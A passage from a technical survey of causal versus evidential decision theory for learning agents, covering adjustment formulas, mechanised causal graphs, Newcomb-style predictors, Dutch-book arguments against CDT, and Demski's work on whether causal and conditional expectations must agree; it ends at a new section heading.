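A causal quantity such as E[U | do(a)] is identifiable if the graph and the recorded probabilities together leave only one possible value for it. The most common way to calculate that value is adjustment. It needs a set of recorded variables Z that the action doesn't affect and that blocks every "back-door" path, meaning every path between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Z blocks a path if it includes a common cause or an intermediate step on that path. A path on which two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, unless Z includes the variable where they meet or one of its effects. If Z meets these conditions,

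E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(z) E[U | a, z]

Huber's formula puts the action's causes in Z, but any set that blocks the back-door paths will do.

The clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe can serve as an example, with a small change. The doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to the rest, but now they depart from this rule at random for one patient in ten. The clinic records who belongs to the oldest fifth:

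| | Share of patients | Given treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest fifth | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 10% | 50% | 25% |

Among the patients who got treatment 0, about 15% recovered, compared with about 24% of those who got treatment 1. Adjusting for age reverses the order:

- Treatment 0: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Treatment 1: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

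A randomised trial would find the same two rates. Without the exceptions, the clinic would have no younger patients on treatment 0, and the 50% in the table would be missing.

The same method works for a whole policy π, provided that the policy uses only information in Z:

E[U | do(π)] = Σ P(z) Σ π(a | z) E[U | a, z]

Bareinboim and colleagues define do(π) as replacing the mechanism that produced the recorded actions with π and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. A policy can therefore do better than the doctors even if it gives each treatment as often as they do. When the doctors always follow their rule, 80% of patients get treatment 1 and 20% of all patients recover. If a policy instead gave treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients, 24% would recover (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4), because treatment 0 would no longer go only to people it can't help.

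If the clinic doesn't record age, no formula can derive the two rates from its data. The proof uses two models that fit the same graph and the same data but disagree about the effect. If the doctors follow their rule without exception, nobody recovers on treatment 0 and 25% recover on treatment 1. One model is the clinic as described, where treatment 0 is better for patients overall. In the other, age makes no difference to recovery, treatment 0 never works, and treatment 1 works for a random quarter of patients. Both models fit a graph with a hidden common cause, because such a graph allows age to affect recovery but doesn't require it. Recording more patients wouldn't help, because the two models predict the same data.

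Pearl devised the do-calculus for harder cases. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), each of which applies when certain paths in the graph are blocked. Other researchers later proved the rules complete, which means that if the rules can't turn a causal quantity into something that can be computed from the record, no method can without further assumptions.

### The agent's place in the graph

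The assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that an arrow means only that one variable may influence another, while a missing arrow rules that influence out. They list three places a graph can come from: a standard template for the type of problem, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that searches for graphs compatible with the data. The algorithm also needs assumptions, such as a preference for simple graphs.

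An agent that is unsure of the causal graph can average over candidate graphs, as Stern proposes. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) prove a causal version of a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational agent chooses as if it were averaging over graphs in this way. But they stipulate that the agent's actions are interventions, and if they aren't, averaging over more graphs doesn't help.

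The definition of do(π) also assumes that every mechanism except the agent's stays as it was, so in Newcomb's problem the opaque box is full as often as it was under the old behaviour. Suppose an agent has so far taken one box half the time against a 90% predictor, and has found the opaque box full half the time. By this definition, "always take one box" is worth $500,000 and "always take both" is worth $501,000. But if the agent started taking one box every time, it would find the opaque box full on 90% of rounds.

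*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines versions of EDT and CDT for an agent that is part of its environment and acts many times. The environment has a hidden state s, such as the contents of an opaque box, which may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation e with utility u(e). Let h be the history of actions and observations. The agent has a model μ that assigns probabilities to the hidden state, its observations and its own actions. The model must give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic, because one can't condition on an event with probability zero.

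All versions of the agent value an action by adding up over the possible observations:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The last term is the value of carrying on with the policy after observing e. The versions differ in the probability they use for P(e):

- The action-evidential agent uses μ(e | h, a) = Σ μ(s | h, a) μ(e | s, h, a).
- The policy-evidential agent uses μ(e | h, a, π), where π is everything it plans to do later.
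- The causal agent uses μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ μ(s | h) μ(e | s, h, a).

Both sums run over the hidden states. The causal agent treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state, because they are part of h, but it doesn't treat its next action that way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the agent's future actions leads to the same prediction about the next observation as intervening on the next action alone, so there is no separate policy-causal agent.

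The three agents behave differently in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Later it may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant, but infected agents are more likely to do it.

The causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten. The action-evidential agent sees the doctor but won't pet the kitten, since petting would be bad news about its health. The policy-evidential agent does neither. It notices at the start that it would refuse to pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and decides that the doctor isn't worth the fee. Suppose that half of all agents are infected, that a kitten turns up half the time, and that infected agents pet it with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.1. Conditional on the policy of never petting, the probability of infection falls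 from 0.5 to

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

The agent makes this update before it has seen a kitten or done anything at all.

Only the causal agent needs the hidden state. The evidential agents' calculations depend on the probabilities of actions and observations, which an agent could learn from a long enough record. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one doesn't change any of those probabilities. The merger therefore doesn't change the evidential agents' choices, but it makes the causal agent choose exactly as the action-evidential agent does.

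In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, one model could have two hidden states, "full" and "empty", each with probability 0.5. An agent takes one box with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The causal agent values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000. Another model could have a single hidden state, in which the agent takes one box half the time. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing. In this model the causal agent values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000. The two models predict the same record of actions and rewards, so a learner can't choose between them by collecting more data. Everitt and colleagues leave the modeller to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and they call a general principle for deciding this an open question.

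A modeller can give the causal agent some influence over a predictor by drawing an arrow from an earlier action to the prediction. In another of their examples, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the predictor acts after the signing, the causal agent signs. With a 90% predictor, signing is worth $600,000 to it, because it will then take one box and the predictor will probably expect this. Not signing is worth $501,000 if it thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. The evidential agents expect $900,000 without a contract, because their policy already makes a favourable prediction likely, so they don't sign. The causal agent pays $300,000 to influence the prediction because its graph contains the contract but not its own policy.

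### Giving the policy its own node

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds the policy to the graph. A mechanised graph has a node for each ordinary variable and another for the mechanism that sets that variable's probabilities given its ordinary causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision D is its policy π. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has arrows to the decision and to the mechanism for the prediction, and that mechanism determines the prediction. The decision and the prediction both have arrows to the utility.

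The paper uses this graph to compare EDT and CDT with functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends choosing how one would like every instance of one's decision procedure to behave:

| | Quantity | What happens in the graph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D = d] | All arrows stay, so the decision is evidence about the policy and therefore about the prediction | One box |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D = d)] | The arrow from the policy to the decision goes, so the decision is no evidence about the prediction | Both boxes |
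| FDT | E[U \| do(π)] | The policy takes a new value, which changes both the decision and the prediction | One box |

FDT's quantity looks like the one that Bareinboim and colleagues use for policies. But changing the policy can affect the box in FDT, where the policy is a variable with its own arrow to the predictor, and not in their approach, where it only replaces the mechanism for the action. The policy-causal agent that Everitt and colleagues considered was no different from the ordinary causal one for the same reason. They treated an intervention on a policy as a series of interventions on actions, and the predictor couldn't respond to any of them.

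If the agent sees the prediction before it chooses, the arrow to the predictor has to start at the agent's policy. With two transparent boxes, the agent looks before it takes anything, so the prediction influences the decision. If the decision also influenced the prediction, the graph would contain a loop, and no predictor could be accurate about an agent that always did the opposite of what it saw predicted. The paper avoids the loop by having the predictor work out what the agent's policy would do on seeing a full box.

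CDT can also choose policies. "Updateless CDT" intervenes on the policy in an ordinary physical graph, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It differs from FDT when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that runs the same source code. In a physical graph, the code causes both players' policies, so changing one player's policy does not change the other's, and updateless CDT defects. FDT uses a graph of logical dependence, with an arrow from the agent's policy to its copy's, and cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concedes that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn such a logical graph from observation and experiment.

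The paper is more specific about the data the causal theories need. For CDT, an experimenter should find agents who resemble the decision-maker and face the same problem, assign them actions at random, and record what they observe and how well they do. The experimenter must be an "outsider to the system", so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. Demski's exploring agent did not meet this condition in XOR blackmail, because the blackmailer could foresee its exploration. For updateless CDT, the experimenter should randomly assign policies instead of actions.

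### Whether a learner can acquire the graph

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that sufficiently capable agents must already have learned a causal model. They consider an agent that makes a single decision after observing part of its environment, and suppose that it still chooses well after many changes to that environment. A change can consist of fixing a variable at some value, transforming it (by adding a constant, for example), or choosing at random among several such changes. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, one can reconstruct from its choices alone the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility.

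A simple case gives an idea of how choices can reveal causes. An agent bets on whether Y will be 1, and an observer wants to know whether X influences Y. Someone announces that they will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. A good bettor backs Y = 1 only when

q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) > 0.5

If the agent starts betting on Y = 1 at q = 0.625, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.8. Suppose the announcement is instead about setting X to 0, and the agent changes its bet at q = 0.833. Then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.6, so X influences Y. The general proof also works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision switches.

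The theorem covers almost all decision problems that meet two conditions. First, the best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed; otherwise the agent could choose well without knowing anything about them. Second, the decision must not influence any variable that affects the agent's utility. The second condition holds for a doctor who sorts patients by risk, or a program that labels pictures. It excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where an action changes the state and the state determines later rewards. Richens and Everitt say this condition mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the results to extend to decisions that affect the environment.

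They also prove a version for agents whose choices fall slightly short of optimal. The errors in the reconstructed model are then roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to choose nearly optimally after such changes.

So a causal model is necessary for this kind of robustness, but the theorem doesn't show how an agent could get one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however simple or rich its reward. Like Cheryl's diary, a record of how often symptoms and diseases occur together generally fits more than one causal graph, and a program that learned the wrong one would make mistakes in some new hospital.

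The theorem doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem. Richens and Everitt value a policy by intervening on the decision, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever anyone does to the boxes. Because the best choice never changes, the problem fails the theorem's first condition, and an optimal agent's choices contain no information about the predictor. Richens and Everitt also exclude changes that override the agent's decision. Those changes would show whether the prediction still matches the agent's action when someone else controls that action.

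An agent that tries to learn the graph by acting has to know which variables its actions set. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, observes that an agent in a physical environment takes actions like moving left, which aren't labeled "intervene on X". The agent's data also have no labels that distinguish one intervention from another.

Lansdell illustrates the need for interventions with two systems of three variables, which one can picture as lights. In one system, the first light turns on the second, which turns on the third. In the other, the first light turns on the second after one step and the third after two. With certain settings, an agent that only watches can't tell the systems apart. Turning on the second light by itself would distinguish them, because the third would follow only in the first system. But the agent must first discover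 which sequence of movements turns on the second light without affecting anything else.

In a small experiment, Lansdell trained a neural network to make such a discovery. The network controlled a marker in a simulated room of 5 by 5 squares, with buttons on three walls and a door on the fourth. Only one button, picked at random for each trial, opened the door. The network watched for 20 steps while another object bounced between the buttons. It then had 10 steps to press the right button and reach the door, which wasn't enough time to try every button. After about 200,000 trials it succeeded most of the time, so it had learned to use the effects it saw the other object cause.

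The inference from the object's movements to the network's was sound because the program picked the working button without regard to what the network would do. If the program had predicted which button the network would go to and made that one work, the door would still have opened after the button was pressed. Nothing in the network's list of movements would have marked those movements as a different kind of event.

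### Causal beliefs that good results confirm

A learner may also start with a wrong causal graph and never find a reason to drop it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that assigns probabilities to different causal models, takes the action that looks best, and updates on what it observes. The agent reaches a steady state when the observations from its best action no longer change its beliefs.

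In their main example, the members of a tribe get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual, because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. Each time, the sun rises, as their model predicts. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model. But they are certain the model is right, so they expect that skipping the ritual would be a disaster and would teach them nothing.

An agent can discover other mistakes by acting on them and seeing the result. Halpern and colleagues also describe a colonial governor who offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting fewer snakes. People start breeding cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the number of cobras rises. The governor's model can't explain the increase, so he changes his mind and withdraws the bounty. Here, unlike in the earlier case, the action that looks best under the false model also happens to test it.

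Learning may also never settle. Suppose an agent considers only two models. In one, going right succeeds 75% of the time and going left 50%; in the other, the figures are reversed. In fact both succeed 50% of the time, so neither model is true. While the agent goes right, its results support the model in which left is better, so it eventually switches to going left. Its results there support the other model, and it switches back. If chance plays no part and the agent's models include the true one, its behaviour does eventually settle, though perhaps on something like the ritual.

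Halpern and colleagues define actions as interventions and assume that the true causal model never changes, which excludes a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Such a predictor can make a false belief much harder to correct. The tribe could discover its mistake by sleeping late once, whereas Kosoy's learner, which believes that taking one box puts the million in the opaque box, can take both boxes repeatedly without discovering its mistake, because a predictor that foresees its actual choices will usually have left the opaque box empty.

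### Experimenting on the policy

Since the mechanised graph has an arrow from the policy to the predictor, an agent might try to learn about that arrow by running the experiment that updateless CDT calls for. It could draw a policy at random, follow it for many rounds, and then draw another. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the one-boxing policy would average 10 a round and the two-boxing policy 5.

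This result is a good estimate of the policy's effect if the predictor reads the policy after each draw. But suppose the predictor read the agent's whole program long ago, including the seed of its random number generator, and filled all the boxes then. It knew which policy the agent would draw for each block, so the averages are again 10 and 5. The draw now has no effect on the boxes, because the program determines both the draw and the boxes' contents. Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing in the first case and two-boxing in the second, even though the agent's record is the same in both.

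A developer could test whether the predictor reads the agent's current policy or relied on its old program by sometimes replacing the policy the agent draws at the start of a block with one chosen by a fair coin. The boxes will match the replacement policy in the first case and the policy the agent had drawn in the second. To run this test without the developer, the agent would need random numbers that the predictor couldn't have foreseen, and its record of policies and rewards doesn't show whether it has them.

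## Whether a learned causal expectation must equal a conditional one

A learner can't determine from its record which causal graph is right, but it might still be able to rule out some causal beliefs. An agent sees what follows each time it takes action a, and if it keeps taking a, its average result approaches E[U | a]. If its causal expectation, E[U | do(a)], stayed far from that average, the agent would seem to be forecasting badly, and it could notice this. Demski has argued on similar grounds that a learning agent's E[U | do(a)] must end up equal to E[U | a].

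Suppose a Newcomb player, for whatever reason, takes one box in half its rounds against the 90% predictor. Its causal expectations are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, but its average payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000. It therefore averages $400,000 more than its causal expectation when it takes one box and $400,000 less when it takes both.

### An agent that knows its own probabilities

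Demski's earliest version of the argument uses a causal graph with separate nodes for the agent's decision, which is its policy, and for the action it then draws. There are four assumptions:

- EDT and CDT work from the same graph, and its arrows fit the probabilities.
- Every action has a positive probability.
- The agent knows its decision.
- Nothing except the decision influences the action.

Since the decision d is the action's only parent, conditioning on d blocks every back-door path, and

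E[U | a, d] = E[U | do(a), d]

The agent knows d, so EDT and CDT give each action the same value. Schulte and Poupart's lemma has the same form, and the tickle defence relies on the same kind of self-knowledge.

If a predictor knows only d, both rules recommend taking both boxes. A predictor that foresees the draw itself violates the last of the four assumptions. Demski considers that assumption the least secure, but thinks that graphs which violate it usually have the causes wrong. The prediction will look like an effect of the action to an agent that experiments with its action, as it does to Kosoy's learner. Demski thinks the agent should treat it as an effect, in which case CDT recommends taking one box.

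A critic can again object that this graph is physically false, but Demski uses "CDT" for any rule that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, including ones that treat a logical connection as causal. The argument is about which counterfactuals a learner should use, so it doesn't show that traditional CDT and EDT agree.

A commenter raised a further difficulty by imagining two distant copies of a deterministic program that choose on the same information. Their actions match perfectly, so by Demski's reasoning each action is an effect of the other, but a causal graph can't contain a loop. Demski replied that an agent should regard itself as controlling an exact copy. The commenter accepted that the loop is less of a problem for exact copies, because there is only one fact about what the program outputs. But the loop remains when two different programs make correlated choices that don't always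 match.

### Expectations that experience could correct

In 2018 Demski defended the conclusion in two posts. In the first, Demski tried to drop the assumption that every action has a positive probability. Jessica Taylor had proposed defining EDT's expectation for an action the agent never takes as the limit of the expectations of agents that take it less and less often. Demski argued that, with this definition, the result also covers agents that don't explore.

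The second post, *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, relies on the learning principle that an agent shouldn't be able to systematically correct its counterfactuals, any more than its other beliefs. Demski's example is a game of matching pennies against an opponent that sees the agent's move before choosing its own. The agent always gets 0, and the other move would always have paid 1. A causal agent learns that the winning move is always the one it doesn't make, so it makes whichever move it least expects of itself. Its expectation for each move settles at 1/2, although it never wins anything. It would therefore turn down an offer of 1/4 not to play, which an evidential agent would accept.

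Demski blames the counterfactuals, though one could instead call the game unfair and excuse the agent. On Demski's view, if the opponent can see the move, the agent will get 0 whichever move it makes, and its expectations should reflect this.

Demski also draws support from two mathematical results, by Sam Eisenstat and Alex Appel, about when an agent would want to keep its own decision rule. Both assume that the agent expects as much from the particular action it selects as it expected before knowing which action that would be. Agreement between CDT and EDT would guarantee this, but Demski notes that other things could too, so the results don't show that the rules must agree.

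The principle also applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking. If CDT and EDT recommend different actions and each agent stops trying the alternative, neither agent tests its expectation for that alternative. Demski concedes that the two agents may therefore act differently forever, as in XOR blackmail, where CDT refuses to pay and EDT pays.

### What a causal expectation forecasts

A causal decision theorist can deny that E[U | do(a)] is a forecast of what will happen when the agent takes a. It is an average over all rounds, including those in which the agent does something else. Writing U_a for what action a would yield on a given round,

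E[U | do(a)] = P(a) E[U | a] + P(not a) E[U_a | not a]

For the player above, the causal value of one-boxing is 0.5 × $900,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $500,000. The $900,000 is the causal theorist's forecast for rounds when the player takes one box, and everyone else forecasts the same amount. The $100,000 is what one-boxing would have paid, on average, on rounds when the player took both boxes. If the player looks into the opaque box on those rounds, it will find the million 10% of the time, as the causal theorist expected.

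*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) makes the same distinction. CDT uses conditional probabilities to value a possible future act, as it would for any other event. It uses unconditional or causal probabilities only for the agent's present options.

This answers the charge of bad forecasting, but it makes some of the agent's choices look stranger. The pennies player can predict that it will win nothing, but under CDT it should still play rather than accept 1/4. The betting arguments against CDT rely on this difference between what an agent predicts and how it values its options.

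### Bets against a causal decision theorist

A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. Demski's first attempt, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses Death in Damascus. The agent goes to each city with probability 1/2 and, as a causal reasoner, gives itself an even chance of escaping. A bookmaker makes two offers:

1. As part of the choice of city, the agent may pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. The bet's causal value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent accepts.
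2. Once it has chosen, the agent may receive 0.5 now for agreeing to pay 3 if it survives. It is now sure that Death will find it, so it accepts.

It ends up 0.5 worse off whether it lives or dies.

Appel objected that a bet can change which action is best, and then the expectations behind the bets change too. Demski answered that the bookmaker can make the bets too small to affect the choice. In 2020 Demski published a more general argument for any action that has a positive probability and different causal and conditional expectations. It works like this for the Newcomb player above:

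1. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells a contract for $2,000. If the player takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $500,000, so the player owes money if the box is empty. If the player takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. The player isn't choosing yet, so it uses conditional probabilities. The contract is worth 0.5 × ($900,000 − $500,000) = $200,000 to it, and it buys.
3. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1,000.
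4. The player now uses causal expectations. If it takes one box, the contract is worth $500,000 − $500,000 = 0. If it takes both, the contract is void. Either way it prefers the $1,000, so it sells and has lost $1,000.

A far-sighted player would refuse to buy the contract, since it can foresee selling at a loss. The bookmaker can get around this by copying the Damascus case and making the second offer unconditional, offering the player $1,000 to take the opposite side of the contract whether or not it bought the contract. The player then expects to take the opposite side in any case, and buying the contract protects it from an expected loss of $199,000. So its first purchase is sensible, and the trouble comes entirely from how it values bets while it is choosing.

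The bookmaker can charge no more than P(a) times the difference between the two expectations, so the possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely. If the player is certain to take both boxes, the contract on one-boxing is worthless to it. Its causal and conditional expectations for two-boxing are then both $101,000, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit there either.

Another commenter questioned whether the argument works for an agent that takes one box only when exploring. Such an agent deliberately takes both boxes and sells the contract, but the contract was valuable because of the rounds when exploration overrides that choice. If exploration also leaves the contract unsold on those rounds, the agent collects on it, so its loss isn't certain. Demski replied that the argument is a criticism of CDT's advice, which is meant for all agents, including those that explore.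 CDT still advises this agent to buy the contract and sell it back for less. The reply supports a criticism of CDT as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't show that an exploring learner would lose money.

### Paying for boxes that are probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a losing game without side bets that CDT recommends playing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so the buyer's average payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

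CDT nevertheless recommends buying. If p₁, p₂ and p₀ are the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither, then box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to at least 1, so at least one box contains money with probability 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The causal value of the better-looking box is then at least $0.05, but the buyer loses about $0.055 on average.

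Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying. But the buyer would lose nothing if it refused both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that an agent following EDT on Monday would also pay if it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

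A learner that keeps a plain average of each option's payoffs would avoid the trap if the seller predicts its actual choices. It would find that buying either box loses an average of $0.25 a round and that declining costs nothing, so it would stop buying.

### Replies from causal decision theorists

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, and would then find $3 half the time and make a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller who sees the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes. Randomising would then cause a loss, so CDT would recommend choosing a box without the coin. They also consider a version of CDT that chooses a whole plan in advance. It refuses Monday's offer, but still buys a box when there is only one decision. They are more favourable to a version in which the buyer has several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set least favourable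 to it. This version declines both boxes here and still takes both in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the buyer shouldn't use the probabilities it had before deliberating. As it leans towards box 1, it should come to think that box 1 is empty, which makes box 2 look better. As it leans towards buying nothing, it should come to think that both boxes are full. No choice is stable, so it should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes $0.50 on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

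If the seller can foresee that as well, there is no stable state. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, but could also understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the matter. This is the relevant case for a program when the seller has its code and random seed, and it isn't clear from Schwarz's theory what the program should do.

The approach works better against an earlier Dutch book by Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?* The agent may press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected this and pays $1 otherwise. It can then bet on the predictor, winning $0.50 if the prediction was right and losing $1.50 if it was wrong. An agent that presses and bets loses $0.50 for certain. On Ahmed's reading, an agent following CDT will do this if it thinks the predictor probably expected it to press. Schwarz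 answers that the agent shouldn't still hold this belief after deliberating. An agent that settles on not pressing will also come to believe that the predictor expected this, so it can expect to gain $0.50 by betting on the predictor. Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent chooses the best of the stable options, which is to bet without pressing.

Another reply accepts that a series of choices can turn out badly even though each was rational. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Afterwards the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Two of the possible plans are:

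| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both, bet the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan pays $50 more in either column, but in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* Schwarz recommends the first. While choosing boxes, the agent doesn't control how it will bet later, so it should treat that choice as if it were someone else's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would likewise do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring this about alone.

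This also explains how a causal agent could lose to Demski's bookmaker without making a mistake at any one moment. The explanation is harder to accept in a case from Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next and −$100 in the remaining one. If it expected a swap, the agent's first box holds −$100 and the next holds nothing. If it expected no swap, the first holds nothing and the next holds $100. Swapping gains $100 for $60 in both cases, so CDT recommends it, and the agent probably ends up with an empty box, having paid $60. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

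Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison because the agent wants the same total throughout, and people who all cared only about the total would have no such conflict. Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts −$100 in the box a causal agent will take first and nothing in the box an evidential agent will take, so the causal agent starts out worse off.

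Solomon tries a different defence, against a case from Jack Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*. An agent chooses between two rooms. One contains $35, and the other contains an envelope with $40 and two boxes, A and B, that share $100. A predictor puts all $100 in B if it expects the agent to take A, all of it in A if it expects B, and $50 in each if it expects the envelope. At least one box always has a causal value of $50 or more, so CDT never takes the envelope. An agent that foresees this expects to do badly in the second room, so it takes the $35 even though the envelope guaranteed $40. Spencer uses the case to move the debate beyond intuitions about single choices.

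Solomon answers that a causal agent may dislike risk. Suppose it squares the probability of getting at least a given amount, and thinks the predictor expected the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. Each box is then worth only $31.25 to it, so it can go into the second room and take the envelope.

The same weighting doesn't settle Oesterheld and Conitzer's case. If the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted box 1 or box 2, each box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so it declines. But once it expects to decline, it thinks both boxes probably contain money. Each does with probability 0.875 and is worth about $1.63, so buying looks attractive again.

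Some defenders of CDT question what such losses prove. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and points out that such cases exist for almost any two theories. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers Adam Elga's related dilemma about determinism using the fact that CDT's verdicts can change as the agent becomes surer of its choice. On the other side, *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) builds a Dutch book against CDT from bets in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which an agent loses its memory between awakenings. It attributes the problem to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect its decision. This diagnosis also fits the pennies player, who keeps playing for a win it knows it can't get.

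### How Demski revised the conclusion

By January 2019 Demski no longer held that CDT and EDT agree whenever the problem is set up properly. *CDT=EDT=UDT* observes that the betting argument is an objection to CDT's inconsistency over time, but EDT is inconsistent over time too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, for example, an EDT agent would commit to one-boxing before it looks, but takes both boxes once it has seen the million. Demski saw no good reason to object only to CDT's inconsistency, and thought the objection pointed towards updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses a policy without updating on what the agent has seen.

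The transparent boxes also show that an agent can be unable to test an action. If the predictor is perfect, the agent sees a full box only on rounds when it is going to take one box. Even an agent that explores never takes both boxes after seeing a full one, so its observations can't contradict any belief about what would happen if it did. Demski shows that a designer can make a logical-inductor agent settle on either choice by giving enough starting wealth to a trader that is optimistic or pessimistic about two-boxing.

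Demski suggested that the agent could get the missing data in other ways. It could run its own program on an imagined full box to find out what it would do, and look at what happens on the rounds when the result is two-boxing. Demski hadn't turned this into a working algorithm, and later withdrew support for the post's general direction while standing by most of its observations.

The 2020 betting argument concluded only that causal and conditional expectations should agree for actions with a positive probability, which is weaker than concluding that EDT is right. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) explains that the difference matters because an agent that calculates its causal expectations from its conditional ones will fail at Troll Bridge. Demski therefore wants the two to agree in real situations but be calculated separately. Suppose an agent's causal expectation is 10 for crossing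 and 0 for staying put. If it imagines having a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation for crossing falls, but its causal expectation needn't. It might then still cross for a good reason, so it can't infer that only exploration or faulty logic would make it cross. The proof therefore fails, and both expectations for crossing can stay at 10.

Demski also found that experience alone may not make the causal and conditional expectations agree. Suppose the clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Under a physical hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10p dollars and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Under a logical hypothesis, they are worth $10 and $1. When p is 0.5, the physical values are $5 and $6. If the agent then takes one box and finds $10, the result seems to confirm the logical hypothesis.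 But an agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis concludes that the box was full this time, so taking both would have paid $11. A trader that bet on two-boxing paying $1 is never shown to be right, and Demski suspects that the physical hypothesis can last forever.

Demski suggests, as possible remedies, constraining counterfactuals further or having the market refund bets about an action if the agent doesn't take it. With refunds, the market would score each hypothesis only on the action the agent took, and the logical hypothesis would win. But a market that scores forecasts this way estimates E[U | a] by design. A causal theorist can object that the disagreement was about how much utility the other action would have produced, and that the refunds remove exactly the bets on that question.

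## Proposals that avoid the choice between the two rules

A learner never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently, so some researchers have tried to describe good learning agents without first choosing between E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)].

### Choosing a rule and a way of learning together

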